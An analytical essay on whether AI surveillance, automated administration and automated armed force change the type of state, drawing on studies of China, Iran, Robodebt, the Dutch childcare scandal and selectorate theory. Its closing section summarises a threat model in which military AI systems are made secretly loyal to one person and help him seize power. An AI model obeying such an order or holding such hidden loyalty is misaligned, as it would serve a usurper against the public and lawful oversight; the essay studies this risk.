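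A quarter is a real but not overwhelming effect, and in two of the four versions of this analysis it is statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

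Xu studied what governments do with the information. In his account, dictators cannot tell radical opponents from mildly discontented people, because both hide their opinions. A ruler who cannot find the radicals can still make them harmless by keeping everyone else fairly content, for example with welfare and public services. Once the ruler can find them, arresting them is cheaper. Xu therefore predicted that better surveillance would lead to more repression and less welfare.

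He tested this by comparing Chinese counties that completed the Golden Shield early with those that completed it later. The first phase, which built the population databases, was complete in about 40 prefectures by 2005. Security spending there then grew by 4 to 12 per cent more than elsewhere, depending on the statistical method, while welfare spending grew less. The shortfall in welfare and other public spending was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so a shift of money to the police could not account for all of it.

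The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. To study its effects, Xu counted political prisoners, using human rights organisations' records of 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017. The pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more people a year than the others, which nearly doubled the average of 0.13. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but he cannot tell which from his data.

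Xu found that more money went to the police, while Beraja and colleagues found that police hired fewer new officers. Both findings could be true if databases produce leads that officers must follow up and face recognition replaces some patrols, but neither study tests this. The evidence is also dated, since Xu's spending data end in 2007 and neither study has data from after 2020. Up to then, the software could match faces and keywords but could not follow a conversation.

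### The calibration dilemma

Much of the later work is about what AI surveillance cannot do. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a score above which the police treat someone as a threat. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who learn that obeying does not keep them safe, and raising it does the reverse. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they think better AI can shift it but not remove it.

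They argue that automation makes the dilemma worse. If the software acts alone, a small error rate across a whole country produces thousands of mistakes. If officials check every alert, a backlog builds and the ruler loses the speed he bought the software for. The models also learn from past behaviour, while people keep changing their slang, routes and apps.

In their account, which they support with cases from China and Iran, the result is "threshold whiplash". Local officials, whose careers depend on preventing trouble, tighten control until people protest, and the central government then abruptly loosens it.

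During the pandemic, China gave residents a health code on their phones that was green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to their home. The system sometimes turned people red for no good reason, and they had no workable way to appeal. In Henan in 2022, depositors who had lost access to their savings in a rural banking scandal found their codes red when they tried to travel to a protest. Local officials had reportedly turned the codes red on purpose.

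That October, a banner on a Beijing bridge denounced the "dictator", and in November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that protests had been growing for months by then, despite heavy surveillance and censorship. The government dropped most of its zero-covid restrictions on 7 December, and it also detained some of the protesters.

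Iran installed AI-driven cameras after the 2022 protests to catch women who broke the law requiring them to cover their hair, but many still went out with their hair uncovered. In January 2026, millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. The government put them down with live ammunition and foreign militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

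These cases show that surveillance does not prevent mass protest, but they are weak evidence for the dilemma. In Henan, officials knew exactly whom they wanted to stop, and the software stopped them, at least for a while, so there was no prediction error. The health codes were also designed to detect infection rather than dissent, and zero-covid had other problems by late 2022, including a faster-spreading variant and a struggling economy. Iran's cameras were used to detect bare heads, so their failure to predict an uprising is little evidence about software designed to predict one.

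The police found some of the Chinese protesters afterwards, which fits a distinction Anastasopoulos and Lian make. They accept that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the police already have a suspect, but claim it is much less reliable at picking future troublemakers out of millions of people with no record.

### Adding a second and a third check

Their main reason for this claim is arithmetic. Suppose a population of one million includes ten real threats, and a test flags 99 per cent of threats and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 10 real threats, along with 1 per cent of the 999,990 others, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. The base rate, the share of real threats in the population, is so low that false alarms far outnumber correct flags even though the test rarely errs.

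Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of computing power can change this. That is true of a single test with a fixed accuracy, but police can test the flagged people again. If the second test errs independently of the first, it will wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the 10,000.

| Independent checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
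|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The odds that a random person is a threat start at 1 to 99,999. Each positive result multiplies those odds by 99, because a threat is 99 times as likely as an innocent person to test positive. After three positive results, the odds are nearly 10 to 1 that the person is a threat.

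These extra checks would also be cheap. On the earlier assumptions, a model could reread everything a person had written or said on the phone in a year for about 37 cents, so rereading all 10,000 suspects would cost under $4,000. The innocent suspects would never know they had been checked. False alarms cause anger when the police act on them, so a government that arrests people only after the third check avoids most of the backlash expected under the calibration dilemma.

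The arithmetic therefore does not rule out that better AI could help. The argument has to depend on whether the checks are independent and on how people respond to them.

Independence is a strong assumption, because some innocent people will look suspicious on every check. If a journalist reads opposition websites, phones dissidents for interviews and attends demonstrations, any model that uses her phone data is likely to flag her. Suppose that a tenth of the 10,000 innocent people are like her and are flagged by every check. The second check cuts the other 9,000 to 90 and the third cuts them to about 1, but the 1,000 remain however many checks the police add. If the ten real threats are flagged too, only about 1 per cent of the flags are right.

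To clear the 1,000, the police need a different kind of evidence, such as bank transfers or the word of somebody who knows her. An informer in her newsroom could quickly tell them that she is only doing her job. This may be one reason China has kept so many informers. Models that understand context should clear some of these people too, so the number will probably fall, but I know of no way to calculate from first principles by how much.

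The police would also struggle to find out whether a test is 99 per cent accurate. With ten real threats in a million people, they have very few past cases to learn from. If they arrest someone in advance, they never discover whether he would have done anything.

The better-supported objection is that people adapt. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people know it is a target. Dissidents avoid words that the police search for and leave their phones at home if the police track phones. The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, describes a related "authoritarian data problem", in which frightened people stop saying what they think, leaving less useful material for training the AI. An earlier abstract of his study, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports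 that censorship software in China became less accurate where there had been more repression. It also reports that accuracy dropped further in crises, when people suddenly spoke openly, and that more data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem.

Data from freer countries helped, but it is only a partial substitute for data from inside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that people there often discuss politics in a different style from people on Western platforms.

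Adapting to surveillance protects small groups better than mass movements. Five conspirators can meet in a forest without their phones. A movement that wants 100,000 people in the street has to tell strangers where to go in words they will understand, and a model that uses context can probably interpret those words too. A government might therefore get better at stopping public organising while remaining fairly bad at finding small secret groups.

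Adaptation also works differently when a protest spreads quickly. Many of the people who marched in Iran may not have known a week earlier that they would, so a search of their messages at that point would have found no sign of it. In a crisis, whether someone is a threat depends largely on what everyone else is doing. The example of ten threats in a million treats being a threat as a fixed trait, and extra checks on individuals do not solve that problem.

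Anastasopoulos and Lian's remaining reason is that officials distort the data. Local officials hide unrest when their superiors want stability, and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. AI could reduce this problem if the central government used it to read citizens' messages without waiting for local reports. AI would not help where local officials control the system, as they did in Henan.

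### Whether a ruler still needs informers

Cheap monitoring clearly extends a state's reach and lowers its costs. It does not change who rules or by what title, and it changes how institutions are arranged only if the police also stop being bound by the law. It is harder to tell whether it changes whose cooperation the ruler needs, because informers took part in the regime as well as supplying it with information.

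Informers could refuse to take part. East Germans whom the Stasi tried to recruit sometimes escaped by telling friends they had been approached, which made them useless as secret informers. Replacing informers with software removes that opportunity. But informers worked separately and did not know who the others were, so they could hardly go on strike together, and it is hard to find a dictator who fell because his informers stopped reporting. Judged by whether it removes people whose refusal could bring a ruler down, replacing informers extends the existing type of state rather than creating a new one.

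East Germany's collapse supports the same conclusion, because the Stasi had plenty of information in 1989. It had informers throughout the opposition, including Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, who later led two of the new parties. Yet when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces let them pass. The regime lacked the will to use force that night, and better surveillance would not have changed that.

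Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that using AI to find opponents does not guarantee enforcement, because a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's government, for example, survived in January 2026 because enough armed men were willing to shoot.

Xu's earlier study gives a reason to think that surveillance could still reduce this dependence. If the police arrest organisers before a protest forms, the ruler rarely has to ask the army to fire on a crowd, so his generals have less power over him. Xu also notes that a large bureaucracy of human watchers can itself threaten a dictator, so needing fewer of them would make him safer too. He would still need the army whenever prevention failed. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Truex quotes an argument like Stead and Hobbs's, that AI would free autocrats from needing people to carry out their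 orders. Surveillance software alone cannot do that, because someone still has to make the arrests.

In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. He argues that digital and in-person surveillance both discourage civic participation, but that digital surveillance does less damage to people's trust in each other and in the regime because no neighbour has betrayed them. This might make digital surveillance easier to live under, and so more durable.

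That advantage may depend on people not thinking about it much. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey experiment with 50 interviews in China, reports that support for digital control fell significantly when people learned more about how it works, especially if they felt personally targeted. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that much of the power of surveillance comes from a bluff. People behave because they might be watched, and the effect weakens once they see the system fail. A ruler therefore can't easily publicize surveillance to frighten opponents without making everyone else think about it too.

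The Stasi's nearly 190,000 informers also had a personal reason to want the regime to last, because each had a secret to hide if it fell. A ruler who replaces informers with software has fewer accomplices and depends more on the people who operate the software. In Henan, the operators of a public-health system used it to keep angry depositors away, and the authorities later punished five officials for it.

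## Administration: decisions made by software instead of officials

Most people deal with government offices far more often than with the police. Officials assess taxes, pay pensions, register births and issue permits, and in some countries software now makes most of these decisions. Whether this changes the type of state depends partly on what the officials did before.

### Weber's case that bureaucracy is a tool

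The classic description of modern officials is Max Weber's *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, which he left unfinished when he died in 1920. In a modern bureaucracy, each office has a fixed area of responsibility. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials have specialist training, work full time from written files and follow general rules. They do not own their posts, and they owe loyalty to the office rather than to a person. Weber thought this arrangement surpassed older ones much as machine production surpasses handwork.

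Officials are loyal to the office, so they will work for almost anyone who runs it. Weber wrote that the bureaucratic apparatus is "easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control over it". An invading army only has to replace the top officials. When Bismarck resigned after decades of making his fellow ministers depend on him, he was surprised to see them carry on as if nothing much had happened.

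*Max Weber: On bureaucracy* points out that the ancient lists of governments include monarchy, aristocracy and democracy but not bureaucracy, which does not belong there because any of them can use it. If officials are a tool, software that does their work is a cheaper one, so on this account automated administration looks like an extension of existing states.

Weber saw officials as more than a tool. He described the ruler, whether king, president or parliament, as a dilettante facing experts, who add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. But he warned that this advantage is not the same as the power to stop a ruler, noting that slaves were indispensable to some economies and still had no power. He described the individual official as a cog in a machine, normally unable to start or stop it.

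### A student grant in three stages

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) shows how an official's role in a decision can shrink until the official has none. One of its cases is the Dutch student grant.

At first, officials in the State Student Grants Department decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They had a lot of discretion over how, or whether, to apply a rule. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were doing. They gave girls less than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided the student could pay for his own education.

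Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the rules became more detailed. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and the official pressed a button to accept it. From 1986 clerks just typed in the forms, and a person assessed a case only if the student objected.

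In the late 1990s the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. Students entered their own details, and the system took income data from the tax authorities and personal data from the municipalities. The remaining staff maintained the system, answered questions and handled objections.

| | Official decides ("street-level") | Official confirms ("screen-level") | System decides ("system-level") |
|---|---|---|---|
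| Official's part in a routine case | All of it | Enters data or accepts the result | None |
| Who has most of the discretion | The official handling the case | The people who write the rules and the program | System designers and their legal advisers |
| How an unusual case comes to light | The official meets or knows the applicant | A clerk notices, or the applicant objects | The applicant objects |

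Discretion moved to the software's designers because someone has to define a statute's vague terms before a computer can use them. For example, a court later rejected how the designers of the grant system had turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. A wrong definition affects everyone it covers, so it can harm more people than a single prejudiced official could.

The change also benefited applicants. The program did not take into account whether they could sew, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research that found decisions complied better with the law when expert systems fully supported them. *Digital discretion*, a review of the literature, suggests that computerised discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. Automation can also remove an official's power to make exceptions. Before the Netherlands automated its speeding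 fines in 1990, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards, the law no longer allowed this.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014, and that computers decide about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The software also selects the cases officials see by marking them as complicated or as a fraud risk. Both systems had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Some of the discretion therefore belonged to programmers who had probably left long before.

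Earlier automation, which did not use modern AI, worked best for laws with an if/then structure, such as a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast, and badly where the law told officials to weigh several interests. Language models can read a doctor's letter and give an opinion on whether someone is fit for work, without anyone first reducing the question to if/then rules. Governments can therefore automate many of the decisions that had stayed with officials. A minister who wanted a stricter reading of "fit for work" would once have had to retrain thousands of assessors, whereas a few people could rewrite a language model's instructions in an afternoon.

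### Delaying, refusing, leaking and making exceptions

An official who dislikes an order can ask for it in writing, delay it, tell a journalist or decide that a family qualifies for an exception. When many officials refuse orders at the same time, they can help bring down a ruler.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, the elected German government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. Senior civil servants in the ministries refused to take his orders, and the central bank would not give him money without a valid signature. Although Kapp held the government's buildings, he could not run the government, and he gave up after four days. A general strike by millions of workers probably did more to defeat him than the civil servants did, and some provincial officials took his side.

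Officials in the Netherlands did much less to obstruct the German occupation twenty years later. In October 1940 the occupiers told civil servants to declare whether they were Jewish, and nearly all of them did. The next year, municipal offices registered about 160,000 people as wholly or partly Jewish. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch official who ran the population registers, designed an identity card that was extremely hard to forge. The Germans and their helpers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, but the excellent registers certainly helped the killers.

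The German officials of 1920 had good reason to expect the elected government back within days. The Dutch officials faced an army that looked likely to stay, and each step they took seemed small. Officials are therefore an unreliable check on a ruler, and they probably work best when the ruler's hold on power is already uncertain. Replacing them with software would remove that check in both situations.

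### Robodebt

Australia automated one of its checks on welfare fraud in the mid-2010s. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the official inquiry, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The legal magazine LSJ reports that the new scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016.

The scheme, known as Robodebt, used income averaging. Australia paid benefits by the fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a year. The system divided each person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. The system would spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and calculate that she had failed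 to report A$13,000. Recipients then had to disprove such debts, sometimes with payslips from years before.

According to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023), the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. It had demanded far more than it collected. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the government later cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts, and that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, bringing the total cost of redress to about A$2.4 billion for a scheme it had promoted as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* adds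 that the new settlement still needed a court's approval and that an inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

In Robodebt, officials chose an unlawful method that required only simple division, not AI. The software worked as designed, and automation let officials apply the method to hundreds of thousands of people without a compliance officer checking each file.

The Conversation's *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times* reports that front-line and junior staff raised concerns but their superiors did not listen. An official investigation later found that twelve public servants, including two former heads of the department, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times.

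The outside checks also failed for years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the roles of government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner, none of whom stopped the scheme. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, notes that it continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings and the department did not appeal them, so each one helped only the person who had complained. The government gave up the method in November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court case it expected to lose.

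The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal publish its important first-level decisions, that agencies open their algorithms to independent experts, and that a public body audit automated decisions. The government also created thousands of permanent jobs in the welfare agency. Few of those responsible faced serious consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published a long investigation in March. An opinion piece in Independent Australia, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, criticised the investigation for nearly exonerating the former minister and a former department head.

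### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials and judges played a larger part in the harm. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International later reported that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored so high.

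Software played little part in what happened next. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so it could demand back a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, from a parent who had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare fee. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. A lawyer at the authority had warned in a 2017 memo that it had wronged parents and should compensate them, but her superiors set the memo aside.

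The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had lost jobs, homes or marriages. Child-protection services took more than 1,600 children from affected families into care, although the national statistics office did not find that the scandal had made this more likely. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data.

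This case counts against the idea that keeping a person in the process protects people. Officials reviewed the Dutch parents' files and judges heard their appeals, but for years both made matters worse. Still, neither scandal produced a new type of state. Journalists, members of parliament and courts were eventually able to force both governments to stop and pay because the governments still answered to them.

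### Six systems in six countries

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal both happened in democracies, so they cannot show whether automated administration looks different under a dictator. Sania and colleagues compared six systems from both democracies and dictatorships. They followed each system through ten stages, from the idea through purchase, testing and launch to its present state. At each stage they looked for features that helped with six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or acting against people before they have done anything.

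| System | Country | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads licence plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Find suspects in crowds |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Looked for welfare fraud in Amsterdam |
| Lavender | Israel | Identified suspected militants in Gaza |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Flags people in Xinjiang to the police |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro |

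One shared feature is that police use ordinary administrative data. The Xinjiang platform draws on medical, utility and second-hand car records. Moscow presented Sfera as a modern way to pay fares, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. In the United States, private owners of Flock cameras share data with police informally, which helps federal agencies get around state laws.

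Human review was sometimes only a formality. Israeli analysts were supposed to verify the targets Lavender selected, but investigative reporters found that they spent about 20 seconds checking that a target was male, although the system wrongly identified people about 10 per cent of the time. American police have to record why they search Flock's data, but the reasons they write are often too vague to audit.

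The systems could do harm without sophisticated decision-making. Investigators found that the Xinjiang platform used advanced cameras to gather information but simple rules to decide whom the police should detain.

The evidence has large gaps. Sania and colleagues relied on public sources in English, most of which they examined in one month in mid-2025, about systems whose owners often want to keep them secret. They found little about how most of the systems were built or tested, and least about oversight in China and Russia and oversight of Lavender. The six cases differ too much in scale and purpose to support a general rule. The researchers also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them for later work, so they were likely to find some resemblance between democracies and autocracies.

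The shared features would be a sign of convergence on a new type of state only if democracies and autocracies were also becoming more alike in who rules, whether law binds officials and whose cooperation rulers need. The study's results point to a difference in whether law binds officials. SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. Amsterdam's officials dropped it after tests showed that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and performed worse than the existing method. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership could have dismantled the system in Xinjiang.

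The comparison supports the view that AI extends existing types of state, but this is not reassuring, because a later ruler would inherit the linked databases and the empty reviews much as Louis Bonaparte inherited the prefects.

### AI agents and merged databases

Governments have adopted AI quickly since those scandals. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave all its staff access to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for work such as reviewing products and preparing inspections. Officials there still sign the decisions.

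Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has gone further in a trial that began in January 2026. Companies in six states use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, and they earn a share of the money they save. A clinician must approve every refusal, so the trial is at the second of the three stages, where an official confirms the software's recommendation. Lavender and the Dutch scandal suggest that the time the clinician spends on each case matters most.

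In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister to remove corruption from public contracts. That December, prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts. The agency head has not been convicted, but the case illustrates Bovens and Zouridis's point that automation moves discretion to whoever builds and runs the system.

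Among democracies, the United States has gone furthest in merging government databases. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give designated officials access to all unclassified agency records. The Department of Homeland Security then linked its system for checking immigration status to Social Security records, so that states could check their voters' citizenship in bulk. Texas checked more than 18 million voters, and the system flagged 2,724 as possible non-citizens. In one county, about a quarter of the people flagged had already given proof of citizenship to another state office.

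Officials who objected to these changes did not stop them. The Treasury's most senior career official left in January 2025 after resisting a request from Elon Musk's cost-cutting team for access to the federal payment system, and the team soon got access. In April the acting head of the tax service resigned over an agreement to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration enforcement. The service had handed over about 47,000 addresses by August, and in November a federal judge ordered it to stop. In this case a court achieved more than a resignation did, which is consistent with Weber's remark about cogs.

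### Whether the structure of power has changed

Nizov's *The Artificial Intelligence Influence on Structure of Power* (2025) argues that AI in public administration transforms the classical structure of the state. In his account, parliaments lose influence to executive agencies because the agencies run the systems and understand the data. He also thinks algorithms bring a new kind of authority, based on expertise and data, which fits none of Weber's three grounds for obedience (tradition, a leader's charisma and law). Nizov, who works at the Russian state-controlled bank Sber, supports these claims more with argument than with evidence.

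Someone who pays an automated tax bill does so because a statute requires it, just as she would if a clerk had calculated the amount, so the authority behind the bill is still legal in Weber's sense. If people instead obeyed software because they thought it made the best decisions, the basis of the rulers' authority would have changed, and so would the answer to the first of the three questions.

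Zouridis and colleagues give the most direct reply to the rest of Nizov's argument. They write that the formal structures of authority "do not change". A software engineer can propose a new link between two databases, but a minister or senior manager has to approve it. Parliament still passes the law and the budget, and citizens can still appeal to a judge. They leave the matter open and call for research on how managers and engineers deal with each other in practice.

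Robodebt is a hard test for this reply, because all of those bodies existed and the scheme still ran for about four years. People could appeal against their own debts and win, but winning did not change the method. The second answer, about institutions and law, would change if courts were permanently limited to correcting single decisions and not the rule behind them. Language models make this more likely. A court can read a statute and, with effort, a program, but a model's instructions may be secret, and the explanation it generates for a decision may not be what produced it.

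AI could also bring back rule by personal favour, which Weber thought bureaucracy had replaced. Older rulers granted favours and privileges to individuals, whereas a modern office is supposed to apply general rules. No ruler could have governed millions of people by favour, because none had enough clerks to know everyone. A ruler with merged databases and language models could treat each person according to their loyalty, approving a loyal applicant's permit and losing a disloyal one's. China's "Uyghur alarm" already sorts people by group. Sorting everyone individually would be very different from the bureaucratic state Weber described, but it would be less new as a form of rule, since kings treated their courtiers this way.

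The reply is weaker on the third question, about cooperation. Ministers and parliaments may keep their formal powers while software replaces the officials who could refuse an unlawful minister. Kapp failed partly because officials would not work for him. If software had been running the ministries and the central bank, pensions and soldiers' wages might have gone out as usual, whoever held the chancellery. A ruler would then depend on the cooperation of different people.

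No government is yet close to replacing all its officials with software. Even at the Dutch tax authority, which automates 90 per cent of returns, officials still handle about 1.1 million a year. A state also needs people to inspect, negotiate, run the software and correct its mistakes. With such a system, a coup leader like Wolfgang Kapp would need the cooperation of perhaps a few hundred administrators instead of many thousands of officials. He could bribe or frighten a few hundred people more easily, although each of them could also do more damage by refusing.

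## Armed force: rulers who need fewer loyal people

Every ruler so far has needed people to use force on his behalf, and those people could refuse. Software might have kept Wolfgang Kapp's ministries running in 1920, but he would still have needed the rebel troops who took Berlin for him. An army of machines that obeyed one person would end a ruler's need for such people, which is the strongest argument that AI could create a new type of state.

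### Why nobody has ruled alone

Around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why a whole nation obeys one man. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he argued, so he depends on his subjects to spy on and beat one another. La Boétie concluded that if they all stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone having to use force.

La Boétie thought people keep serving a tyrant partly out of habit and partly because so many of them gain from it. In his account, five or six men influence the tyrant directly, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more owe their posts to the six hundred. He believed this chain of favours protected a tyrant better than his guards did.

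David Hume argued in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that a tyrant needs the willing support of his soldiers. The governed always outnumber their governors, so force is on their side, and rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion, Hume meant the belief that a government is useful or has a right to rule. He applied the same reasoning to a ruler's own guards. Even an Egyptian sultan with his slave soldiers, or a Roman emperor with his Praetorian guards, must have "led his mamalukes, or prætorian bands, like men, by their opinion". Fear was not enough, because one man can hurt only the few people within his reach, and everyone else fears him because they expect his men to obey.

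Both arguments assume that a ruler has only one body and so needs other people to watch and fight for him. A ruler who commanded a hundred thousand armed drones could do both without his subjects' help, on whatever scale he could pay for. His subjects would still outnumber him, but they might no longer have the greater force.

### What a supporter costs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues later quantified this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which describes every state by two quantities. The selectorate, S, is everyone who could in principle become one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs. In a one-party state, S might be several million party members and W a few hundred generals and senior officials.

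A ruler keeps his coalition by making loyalty pay better than betrayal. Suppose the state has $1 billion a year to hand out, and a rival offers to split all of it among W people if they help him take over. The offer covers only the first year, because once in power the rival can choose new supporters from the selectorate of S people. Each person who helped him then has only a W/S chance of being kept on.

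Let p be what the present ruler pays each supporter per year, and suppose supporters value next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's. Staying loyal is then worth 10p in today's money. Betrayal is worth the rival's first payment plus a W/S chance of the same salary from next year on, which is worth 9p. With R standing for the $1 billion, the ruler is safe if

10p ≥ R/W + 9p × W/S

| Kind of coalition | W | S | Rival's offer to each | Ruler must pay each | Ruler's total bill |
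|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a small nobility | 1,000 | 2,000 | $1 million | $182,000 | $182 million |
| Leadership of a mass party | 1,000 | 1 million | $1 million | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Ten essential people | 10 | 1 million | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| One essential person | 1 | 1 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |

The party leaders accept less for their loyalty than the nobles do because they know a new ruler could easily replace them. But shrinking the coalition from 1,000 people to one saves the ruler almost nothing, because a rival can offer the one remaining supporter the whole bribe that the thousand would have shared.

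The formula is undefined at W = 0 because it divides by W. A rival then has nobody to bribe, and the ruler's bill drops from $100 million to nothing. Going from one essential supporter to none therefore matters more than all the earlier reductions combined.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues assumed, like La Boétie and Hume, that no leader rules alone, so they did not design the theory for this case. The full version also includes public goods such as roads and clean water, and it explains that dictators with small coalitions tend to neglect them because a few hundred people are easier to please with cars and contracts. It does not predict what a ruler who has to please nobody would do. He might build hospitals or let a province starve, and neither choice would endanger him as long as he did not need the province's workers or taxes.

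The quantities are also hard to measure. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the usual index of W mostly measures how democratic a country is. This problem matters less for the argument about AI, which depends only on whether a ruler has any essential supporters.

### How dictators have fallen

Essential supporters have been the main danger to dictators. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as ministers and army officers removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and 30 more gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

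Even the uprisings usually needed help from inside the regime, since unarmed crowds rarely win unless some soldiers refuse to shoot. If the soldiers were machines, a ruler would have less to fear from both his generals and popular uprisings.

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz studied how long whole regimes last, using data on 280 dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. Military regimes lasted about 7 years on average, regimes built around one man about 11, and those run by a dominant party about 26. Monarchies tended to last even longer. A party regime can survive the loss of its leader because thousands of members have careers to protect and a procedure for choosing a successor.

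These figures suggest that a dictator who replaced his party and officers with machines would be taking a risk, because he would be building a one-man regime, and such regimes have been fairly short-lived. But they have often failed because of the relatives, officers and officials around the leader. AI might replace those people, so the past record may be a poor guide to his prospects.

### Forces that obey one person

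Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how this dependence could end. It assumes AI systems that are better than the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Both are well beyond what existed in 2025.

Armies would adopt military AI systems because their rivals were adopting them. Someone would then have to decide whose orders the systems follow when the law and the head of state disagree. The head of state is often commander-in-chief, which gives him a legitimate reason to want final authority, and war or the threat of it could cut short the debate. If the designers gave his orders too much weight, the systems would also obey an order to seize power. Automating part of the army could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few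 battalions while the rest stood aside. Forethought also warns that someone with enough control over the systems' development could make them secretly loyal to himself.

Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. Automated forces would remove that protection. They would also weaken the usual responses to a coup, since a ruler could replace officials who resigned and workers who went on strike. Forethought argues that he could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him.

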